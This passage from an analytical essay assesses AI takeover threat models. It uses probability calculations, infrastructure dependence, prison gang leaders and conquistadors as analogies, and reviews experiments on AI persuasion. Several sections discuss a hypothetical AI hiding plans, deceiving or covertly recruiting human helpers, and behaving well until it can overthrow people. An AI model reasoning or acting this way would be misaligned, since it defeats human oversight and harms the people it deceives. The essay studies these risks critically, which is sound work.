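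Calculations can still show which assumptions matter. The earlier ten-step example showed that retries can make a plan with many steps much more likely to succeed, but it left out the risk that a failure exposes the whole plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt at a step has an 80 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A ten-step plan then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time with one attempt per step, and 92 per cent with up to three.

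Now suppose that each failed attempt may expose the plan, and that exposure ends it. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failure exposes the plan. The chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing is

*r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*),

and the chance of completing a step within three attempts is

*p*(1 + *r* + *r*²).

The plan's chance of success is this number raised to the tenth power. If there is no limit on attempts, the chance of completing one step becomes *p*/(1 − *r*).

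| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 74% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 30% | 31% |

Continuing to try raises the chance of success a great deal when failures go unnoticed, but very little once people notice half of them. In the bottom row, going from three attempts to an unlimited number adds only about 0.3 of a percentage point, though rounding makes the difference look larger in the table. Much of the dispute between defenders of the strong claim and their critics is therefore about retries and detection, even when they seem to be arguing about intelligence.

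Intelligence affects *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If *p* were 95 per cent, a plan with up to three attempts per step would succeed about 77 per cent of the time, even if half of all failures exposed it, because there would be few failures for people to notice.

The number of steps matters just as much. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the 74 per cent in the middle row would fall to about 5 per cent. This favours a plan like Yudkowsky's, which involves a handful of people, over one that needs hundreds of deals to go right. Karnofsky could answer that most of the deals in his scenario are replaceable, so one landlord's refusal would not stop others from renting to an AI's allies.

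The calculation also assumes that exposure always ends the plan, but people may ignore a warning, disagree about it or respond too late. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out exposure caused by success, such as when the trading system attracts attention by making too much money.

### Many plans and shared failures

Defenders of the strong claim often say that finding flaws in one scenario is pointless, because a superintelligence would have many others. Karnofsky expects the AIs to combine methods, for example by hiding on a company's servers until they have recruited some important allies. RAND's report likewise says a capable adversary might use several methods together.

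Suppose a system has 20 plans, each with the 11 per cent chance of success from the first column, and can try them all. If the plans fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 per cent.

Critics reply that the failures would have common causes. Every plan that needs new molecular machines fails if nobody can build them quickly. If people discover one plan, they become suspicious of the others, and a system that loses its servers loses all its plans at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some common obstacle blocks every plan, and that each plan's overall chance of success is still 11 per cent. The system's chance of success then can't exceed 50 per cent, however many plans it has. If the chance of a common obstacle is 80 per cent, the limit is 20 per cent.

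Common causes can also help the system. If it were extraordinarily good at judging people, every plan that relied on persuasion would become easier. This correlation makes it more likely that nearly all the plans would work or nearly all would fail, so a long list of scenarios is less informative than it looks.

Some of the plans on such lists would cause damage without giving anyone control. A participant in the discussion of MIRI's appeal brought up Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers could not have used it to run Iran's nuclear programme.

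### Who would keep the power on

Any system trying to survive would probably face the obstacle Lee pointed out, its dependence on the people who keep its computers running. Servers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and power stations need fuel, operators and repair crews. Most data centres have diesel generators, but the fuel on site usually lasts only days. RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable, says that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

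Chips would be the hardest part to replace. The most advanced ones require lithography machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company that buys parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI that took over a chip factory would still need most of the industry that supplies it.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes the danger seriously and treats this dependence on people as central. It argues that an AI that can't replace people remains vulnerable, because it needs constant electricity and a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or disconnect. People could see it building ordinary robots to do the work and might attack before the robots were ready. Yudkowsky's tiny machines would avoid this problem by growing fast and out of sight, which explains why so many scenarios include them.

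The essay sketches an alternative in which an AI secretly gains power in one country through human puppets and builds its robots there. The essay's guess is that this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. According to the essay, the robotic infrastructure would also have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and hiding it could be difficult. A year seems very short for growth on that scale.

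A superintelligence could start with existing robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) puts the number in use in the millions, counting autonomous cars, drones and machines in homes and businesses. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024. Most of those are arms fixed in one place, so they can't walk to a broken transformer and repair it. Humanoid robots might, but Vermeer and colleagues describe the market for them as nascent.

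Suppose the number of capable robots had to grow from five million to five billion, about one for every person of working age. That is ten doublings, which would take ten years if robots and their factories could double in number every year. To finish in one year, they would have to double about every five weeks, along with the mines, power plants and chip factories. An AI would need fewer robots if it wanted to maintain only its own computers, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industry could be.

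### Rule over people and patience

An AI could depend on people's work without needing their consent. The staff of a power station keep it running because their families need electricity, and they would probably go on doing so under a government they hated. An AI that ruled people could rely on this. As the essay on robotic infrastructure points out, an AI without robots could gain supreme power by enslaving people, or could kill them if it didn't mind being destroyed. To keep running without people, it would need robots.

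Even so, workers who know they are serving an AI can cut off a particular data centre while leaving the hospitals connected. To prevent this, the AI would have to watch them, threaten them or make itself so useful that people would lose a great deal by switching it off.

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario can avoid confrontation for a long time by cooperating. They do useful work, people build more servers and robots for them, and they turn against people only when they have a real chance of winning. A participant in the discussion of MIRI's appeal imagines an even more patient AI that waits 50, 100 or 500 years and helps prevent wars and power failures in the meantime because it needs the computers.

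This is probably the best reply to the argument from dependence, because people would willingly maintain the AI until it no longer needed them. It also removes most of the time pressure that makes secret plans fragile. An AI that behaves well leaves no evidence such as refused bribes or suspicious orders.

Waiting also has risks. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that planned to act in ten years would have to influence its successors or hope that they wanted the same thing. Rival systems might catch up, and researchers might learn to detect hidden goals. Karnofsky removes most of these risks by assuming that people consistently build AIs that want to overthrow them, and that these AIs cooperate with each other. Without that assumption, an AI might do better to act early and accept worse odds.

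People's position could also weaken while they wait. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to fix ports, refineries or power lines after an attack. By then a country might find it hard to switch its machines off, even if it knew which ones to distrust.

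## Historical cases of people who acted through others

Takeover scenarios are hypothetical, but some real people have gained a great deal of power while doing little of the physical work themselves. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of imprisoned crime bosses. Another example is a commander who lands with a few hundred soldiers and conquers an empire with an army of local allies. The opponents of such people, unlike lions, could understand a plan and warn each other.

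### A gang leader and his visitors

Larry Hoover was already leading a Chicago street gang when he went to prison for murder in 1973. Twenty years later he was still "chairman of the board" of the gang, the Gangster Disciples. It had about 6,000 members and took in about $100 million a year, according to *Hoover v. United States*, a 2001 Department of Justice brief. Two other directors ranked just below Hoover, followed by governors, who each supervised drug sales in one area, and then assistant governors, regents, coordinators and soldiers.

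Hoover gave his orders to visitors. Many were gang officials, as the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (2000) notes, so he could speak directly to people with the authority to carry the orders out. These officials had good reasons to stay loyal. Their rank gave them a share in a very profitable business, and the gang also operated inside prisons, so an official who betrayed it could not expect to be safe after an arrest.

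In the autumn of 1993, federal agents hid transmitters in the visitors' badges and listened from Chicago. They left the link open, so Hoover's messages still got through while the case against him grew. They had to stop listening just before Christmas, when a visitor found a transmitter, but by then they had some of the prosecution's strongest evidence. Hoover received a federal life sentence and went to a maximum-security prison in Colorado.

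Hoover remained influential after his move to Colorado. *United States v. Clemon*, a recent appeal ruling, describes him as still the gang's recognised leader. Anthony Dobbins, a member who spent several years in the same prison, grew close to him and was promised a seat on the gang's board. Dobbins wrote to and called another member, Warren Griffin, about Hoover's reported displeasure with some of the gang's regions. In 2018 Griffin tried to replace the gang's governor of Missouri, who refused to step down, and a man died in the gunfight that followed. Three weeks later Griffin and Dobbins murdered an older member whom they considered disloyal.

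It is unclear how much of this Hoover wanted. The gang had split into factions, and a member who could claim to speak for Hoover had an advantage over his rivals. An imprisoned leader can do little to correct people who misuse his name.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it. Here the agent is called a "helper" to avoid confusion with AI agents. The helper has his own aims and knows things the principal doesn't. The woman with the leaking roof can't tell beforehand whether the roofer is any good, or afterwards whether he replaced every cracked tile.

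She can pay him well enough that he wants her custom again, check his work, or persuade him to care about it. Suppose a helper could gain an amount *g* by cheating, the principal would find out with probability *q*, and a helper who is found out loses future benefits worth *V*. A helper who thinks only of money stays honest if

*qV* > *g*.

Better pay raises *V* and closer monitoring raises *q*. Persuasion instead makes the helper care about something besides money. Criminals can also threaten violence to increase what a helper would lose by cheating.

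Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, studied how the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a Brazilian gang run from prison, gets dealers to pay for drugs it supplies on credit. Over five months, the gang supplied 640 kilograms of crack and cocaine to about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities, extending about $3.2 million in credit, or $6,400 per dealer. A dealer who kept the money could falsely claim that police had seized the drugs in a raid. If the gang detected half of these lies, its future goodwill would have to be worth more than $12,800 to the dealer for him to be better off paying.

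Most of the credit was apparently repaid, since the researchers estimate that the share of unpaid debt was smaller than the gang's markup of 30.7 per cent. The gang punished unpaid debts only by suspending or expelling the debtor. It kept careful records of each member's offences, so even a short suspension damaged his reputation with other criminals. The gang used its profits to pay for members' funerals and families' transport to distant prisons. It also spent $500 on Easter eggs for children.

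An AI system could do most of this, since it involves records, fair rules, payments and presents. But the PCC also has a great deal of force in reserve. It controls more than 135 prisons in the state of São Paulo, and a dealer there has a fair chance of ending up in one. The political scientist David Skarbek similarly argues that drug dealers in Los Angeles pay the Mexican Mafia, another prison gang, because they expect to go to jail, where the gang could hurt them. In *Criminal Extortion*, he adds that this kind of extortion depends on the victim as well as on the gang's power in prison. An accountant who never expects to go to jail would have much less reason to pay.

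Hoover had an organisation and a reputation before he was imprisoned, and a new AI system would have neither. But some prisoners have started with very little. A handful of inmates founded the PCC in 1993, and by 2018 it had some 29,000 members. Raffaele Cutolo, from the Naples area, spent nearly all his time from 1963 onwards in prison and founded his Nuova Camorra Organizzata there, according to Il Mattino's *Raffaele Cutolo resta in carcere* (2020). His sister Rosetta passed on his orders and ran the business outside. The group grew to about 7,000 members, then lost a war against rival clans, and the authorities moved him to an island prison. ANSA's *Cutolo house arrest bid fails* (2020) reported that judges refused him house arrest in 2020, when he was 78, and noted that he was still a "symbol" for the Naples underworld.

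These men did build organisations from inside prison, but they lived among possible recruits. Cutolo could meet other inmates in person and offer them protection, whereas a superintelligence running on a server would have no fellow inmates to recruit this way.

### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. By these figures, about 99 out of every 100 soldiers on his side were not Spanish. The figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting rapid AI progress. He took them from Wikipedia and stresses that he is not a historian, but even if the numbers are rough, the allies far outnumbered the Spaniards.

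At first Cortés could not talk to these people directly. He spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a castaway who had learned a Mayan language, and Aguilar spoke Mayan to Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated it into Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Cortés had no way to check what either of them said. Malintzin soon learned Spanish, so Cortés no longer needed Aguilar to interpret.

Most of Cortés's army came from peoples who were already enemies of the Aztecs. The city-state of Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. Its soldiers first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, and the city took the Spaniards in after they fled Tenochtitlan with heavy losses in the summer of 1520. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a participant cites a history of the conquest to argue that local peoples were looking for allies against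 the strongest power in the region. From Tlaxcala's point of view, the Spaniards were the helpers. The Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status after the war, but the Spaniards broke treaties and ended up ruling the whole region.

Historians also have to allow for who wrote the accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish authors presented the conquest as a just war. Cortés was writing to his king after an expedition that the local governor had tried to stop, so he had a strong reason to credit events to his own good planning.

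Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the troops the governor sent to arrest Cortés. It killed huge numbers of people in Tenochtitlan, including the new emperor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies.

### Kokotajlo's three precedents

Kokotajlo uses the case in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His second example is Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and a plague. Pizarro captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, killed him and then ruled through a puppet.

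The third is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and he fought states that sometimes had more cannons than he did. Like the others, he relied on local allies.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more experience of meeting and conquering strangers. In the later talk, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise advise one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler of the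 winners.

Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from a plague, and that Cortés had made much progress before smallpox arrived. He also thought disease could have reduced the empires' strength by 90 per cent at most. A force that seemed to have beaten an enemy 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable. His critics replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people can hardly organise anything. If its strength fell by 99.9 per cent, the enemy would be only ten times as large as the attacking force. Kokotajlo added a proviso that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

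Other readers put more weight on armour and horses. Kokotajlo's answer about armour is fairly good. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as effective, and the Aztecs came close to wiping out the Spaniards more than once.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the conquistadors did so much in person. Cortés and Pizarro each led his own armed men in seizing an emperor, and much of what followed depended on those two kidnappings. They also gained their audiences with the emperors partly by claiming to represent a great king. An AI system could send messages to a head of state, but it would have to find people to carry out a kidnapping.

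### Attempts that failed

All these cases are famous because somebody succeeded, and we can't work out the odds from successes alone. If 300 adventurers each had a one per cent chance of conquering an empire, we would expect about three to succeed, and most of the others would be unknown today.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He also predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third from around the same time, and then found Afonso. That discovery is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was looking for another success. The three cases also aren't independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

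When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Adding the two that succeeded makes eight to fourteen attempts, a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent. That rate is high for such a mad undertaking, but it depends on a guess made on the spot.

The closest match to Cortés is Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the troops sent to arrest him. Narváez had about twice as many men, but Cortés beat him and took over his army. In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men to attempt a conquest of his own. Only four of them reached Mexico. His men had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés's, but found no rich empire with resentful subjects who might join them. The Maya were much harder to conquer than the Aztecs, perhaps because they had no single ruler to capture.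 Their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. Even Afonso failed to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to his rivals.

Some crime bosses have also failed to keep their power from prison. Giuseppe Morello, once the "boss of bosses" of the American Mafia, spent 121 months in prison. After his release in 1920, a rival kept him from regaining his position, according to the history site The American Mafia. Carlos Marcello had run the New Orleans underworld for almost forty years but lost most of his political influence almost as soon as he went to prison in 1983. Crime Library's *Carlos Marcello* partly attributes this to his brother, who lacked the energy to run the business for him.

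Coups are easier to count than conquests. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. An AI system's odds would probably be lower, because the count covers only open attempts by soldiers and other insiders, who already had people under their command. It also leaves out plots that the police broke up before anyone acted.

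### Costs for a superintelligence

A superintelligence could supervise people far more easily than Hoover could. Nobody can personally direct 6,000 people, so a gang that size needs ranks. If each person directs ten others, it takes four levels to reach everyone. If each level passes on an order correctly 90 per cent of the time, only about two-thirds of orders reach the bottom intact. A system that can attend to thousands of people at once could talk to each of them directly, without needing people like Dobbins or Griffin to interpret its wishes.

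Difficulty communicating limited earlier prison gangs. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek says mobile phones have almost removed this barrier, and that prison directors describe the phones as an unstoppable force. An AI system with an internet connection could communicate easily from the start. It could also remember every conversation, compare what different helpers told it and notice when a story changed.

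But ranks also protect a leader. A soldier who turns informer may know only the coordinator above him, whereas any of the 6,000 could show the police his messages from the system. Detailed records can also expose a leader. Lessing and Denyer Willis could study the PCC's accounts because the authorities had seized them. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles used written rules as evidence when they accused a Mexican Mafia member of running street gangs from his cell, according to KQED's *How Imprisoned Mexican Mafia Leader Exerts Secret Control Over L.A. Street Gangs*. A system could encrypt its own copies, but a helper could still photograph a screen.

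Threats would probably be harder for a superintelligence to use. It has no body, so it would have to hire someone to carry out any violence, and that person would be another helper to pay and watch. Blackmail wouldn't require violence, but the victim could still go to the police.

The system would also find it harder to make promises that people believe. People trust an employer's promise of future pay partly because they can sue if they aren't paid. An AI system has no legal standing, so a helper who knows what it is might want to be paid first, and could then disappear with the money. Cutolo had the advantage of a sister who could act for him. The system could use a front man to sign contracts, but he would also legally control the money.

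The PCC's members share the experience of prison, and the Tlaxcalans shared an enemy with Cortés. A system could pretend to be a fellow believer or an old neighbour, and could keep thousands of such stories consistent better than any human liar. It would still have to maintain the pretence whenever a helper suggested meeting in person.

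## Experiments on whether AI can persuade people

An AI system without allies like Cutolo's sister or Cortés's soldiers would have to win over strangers, mostly by text. Researchers can test this ability by letting people talk to an AI and measuring what changes. In informal, unpublished online chat games in 2002, Yudkowsky played a captive AI and talked at least two of the people guarding it into letting it out, according to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. More recent trials use real AI systems and thousands of participants.

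### How the trials work

Participants usually come from a website that pays people to take surveys. Each reads a statement, such as that the UK should raise the state pension age, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk to an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, whose members might chat with an AI about recycling instead. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average, so any difference between them at the end should come from the conversation or from luck, and luck matters less in larger trials.

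Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the control group ends at 41 and the other group ends at 50. Researchers would call this an effect of 9 percentage points. This is an average, so the effect may have been 9 points for everyone, or 45 points for one person in five and zero for the rest. It does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and humans. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the study collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, most of them about ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. The six AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 295 human persuaders included members of the public, winners of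 an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could prepare in advance, and there were cash bonuses of £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts. The 19 canvassers in one study had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The debaters still lost after the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments.

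The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The researchers also tested a version that had to match the debaters' typical message length (about 51 words) and wait before sending (about 92 seconds). This version made only about 12 claims per conversation, and the coached debaters were just as persuasive. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, hardly any difference between people and machines remained.

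A debater can make far more points a minute by speaking than by typing, so AI might do less well against one in person. The chat rules may have slowed people down further by preventing them from pasting in prepared answers. The researchers add that an AI that out-argues strangers may not out-argue someone the listener knows and trusts. A recruit's wife or colleague might therefore talk him out of a plan even if her arguments were worse than the AI's. But a system that can only produce text would be using the medium that suits it best.

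### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier and much larger study also found that AI persuades mainly with facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The average effect was 9.4 points. A chat with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

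The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did not work as well. Giving the model information about the listener added less than a point, though tailored manipulation is a common worry.

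Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second AI model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best methods could reach an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

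The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. Across the whole study, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate. For a later version of GPT-4o, 78 per cent were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 per cent when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. However, lying does not seem to have made it persuasive. Another model, told to make things up, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors did little to make the AI less persuasive in a nine-minute chat, but a human helper who had to stay loyal for months would have time to check its claims.

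Making models larger brings smaller and smaller gains in persuasiveness. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages on American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little left to gain that way.

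The larger study of conversations found a similar pattern. If a developer multiplies the computing power used in training by *c*, the best-fitting line predicts a gain of

1.59 × log₁₀ *c*

percentage points. Ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, and a gain of 10 points would take about two million times as much. This counts against the idea that persuasive power simply grows with the size of the model. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably differ from these models in more than size.

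Newer models have become more persuasive relative to people. Earlier research with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports trials in a similar setting with 19,145 participants. Talking to an AI produced a 20-percentage-point rise in support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, while a real campaign advertisement produced a 13.5-point rise. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation ran to seven turns, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from spending more time with people.

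### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The study with debaters and canvassers had a follow-up about ten months after most of the policy conversations and about five months after the rest. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had faded too.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who has learned that a particular claim is false may have less reason to return to their old view than someone who has heard one side of an argument about pensions.

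The fading of persuasion's effects matters a good deal for a takeover plan that relies on long-term allies, as Karnofsky's does. It matters little for Yudkowsky's plan, which needs a helper only once. An AI could keep talking to its long-term allies, but it is unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or just become tiresome.

### From opinions to actions

People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so some trials also measure what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to pig welfare. To sign, people had to give their names and email addresses and agree to receive emails from the organisation. A conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by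 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight approaches in the later experiment at getting people to sign. Opinions changed most among people who had not already supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had. The AI was apparently better at getting sympathetic people to act than at getting opponents to do so.

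The AI was less successful at persuading people to do a boring task. Participants could raise money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out just one petition, about child poverty.

In the study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked for about ten minutes, either to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children.

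In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. A revised version in November put the figures at 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three. The ratio is uncertain, because in the first analysis the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from almost zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, and was probably at least 6 pence.

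Canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type. The money was a small windfall, and few people object to the charity. Someone who gives Save the Children 20p of an unexpected £1 might still refuse to send a stranger £20 of their own. When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

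An experiment on shopping is particularly relevant to secret plans because it tested hidden persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had an AI steer people towards sponsored products. About 61 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when the AI promoted such products freely, compared with about 27 per cent when they only appeared in the chat. When the AI had to hide that it was trying to persuade, about 41 per cent chose one. Concealment reduced the AI's effect by more than half but did not eliminate it.

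### Warnings

People who learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them sometimes become harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares a plain label with a notice that the chatbot intends to persuade. The label did little, but the notice reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect on all 60 British policy issues in the trial. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), another team tested a short general warning that AI systems can have hidden motives and select their facts. The warning also offered some protection in two studies with 3,208 people.

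Warnings did not always help. Labelling products as sponsored and telling shoppers that the AI would promote some of them lowered the share who chose a sponsored product by about 6 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but removing the facts and arguments made the AI much less effective. Perhaps people don't mind a speaker's motive when the evidence is good, but on political questions they suspect that the evidence was chosen to suit one side.

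An AI with a secret plan would not reveal it, but someone else may warn its users, and a general warning takes only a few sentences.

### Paid attention and opposing voices

The trials pay people to sit through a conversation that they could leave at any time outside a trial. In his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these studies, argues that a message's effect on the public depends on both how many people see it and how strongly it affects each of them. An AI that is twice as persuasive as an advertisement has no greater total effect if only half as many people will listen to it.

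Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. A shift of that size would leave most committed voters voting as before, which is one reason to doubt that chatbots will soon decide elections.

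*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It concludes that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because so few people would see their arguments, but predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them. An assistant that people already consult every day also avoids the cost of getting their attention.

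Nobody argues the other side in these conversations, either. In an election, opponents answer each other's claims and journalists check them, and the effects of competing messages may partly cancel out. A secret recruiter would try to keep the recruit from hearing other views, for example by asking them not to tell anyone, but that request is itself a warning sign.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether to trust the speaker. On his account, propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless the audience is already inclined to agree.

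Mercier also thinks that good arguments change minds, which is consistent with the finding that AI systems persuade with facts. But an AI seeking help with something harmful would have few good arguments for it. It would have to lie about the purpose or find someone who didn't care about the harm.

### A ladder of cooperation

The trials measure acts that demand very little of people compared with what some takeover plans would require. The table lists the acts from least to most demanding.

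| What the person does | Trials that measured it |
|---|---|
| States an opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues on 707 political issues; Chen and colleagues on immigration and wages; Lin and colleagues on candidates; *Just the Facts* on conspiracy theories |
| Takes a small action at little cost | Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions; Hackenburg and colleagues on donations; *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* on purchases |
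| Cooperates for weeks or months | None of these |
| Keeps a serious secret or breaks the law | None of these |

An AI's success in persuading people to take small actions is weak evidence about whether it could persuade them to take the more serious ones further down the table. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, whereas a person who helps with a crime could lose their job or go to prison. Researchers can't ethically test how many people an AI could talk into a real crime, so evidence about such actions will probably remain limited.

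In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience by ordering volunteers to give what they believed were severe electric shocks to a man in another room. With the experimenter beside them, about 65 per cent continued to the highest voltage. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about 21 per cent did, and some volunteers gave weaker shocks than ordered while assuring him that they were obeying. This suggests that an AI without a body would find it harder to make people obey, but that a substantial minority still might.

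Deception can make a serious act look like a small one. Yudkowsky's unwitting helper thinks he is doing an odd but harmless favour, so the trials on small actions are more relevant to him than to a knowing accomplice. To deceive him, the AI has to tell a convincing story and plan for what he will do if he stops believing it.

### A few willing people

The average effect in a trial can be misleading when a plan needs only a handful of helpers, because such a plan does not depend on the average person. Mercier discusses a 2016 rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Many people said they believed it, but hardly any acted on it, apart from a few who left the restaurant bad reviews. One man, however, went there with a rifle and fired it inside. Counting believers would have greatly overestimated the danger, while looking only at how the typical believer behaved would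 have missed the gunman.

Even a large trial could easily miss people like him. Suppose researchers asked *n* people to do something illegal and all of them refused. If the true share of willing people is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit on *p* of

3/*n*.

The trial with debaters and canvassers had 6,923 people. If a trial of that size found no one willing, the true share of willing people could still be as high as about one in 2,300, or 430 in every million. Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

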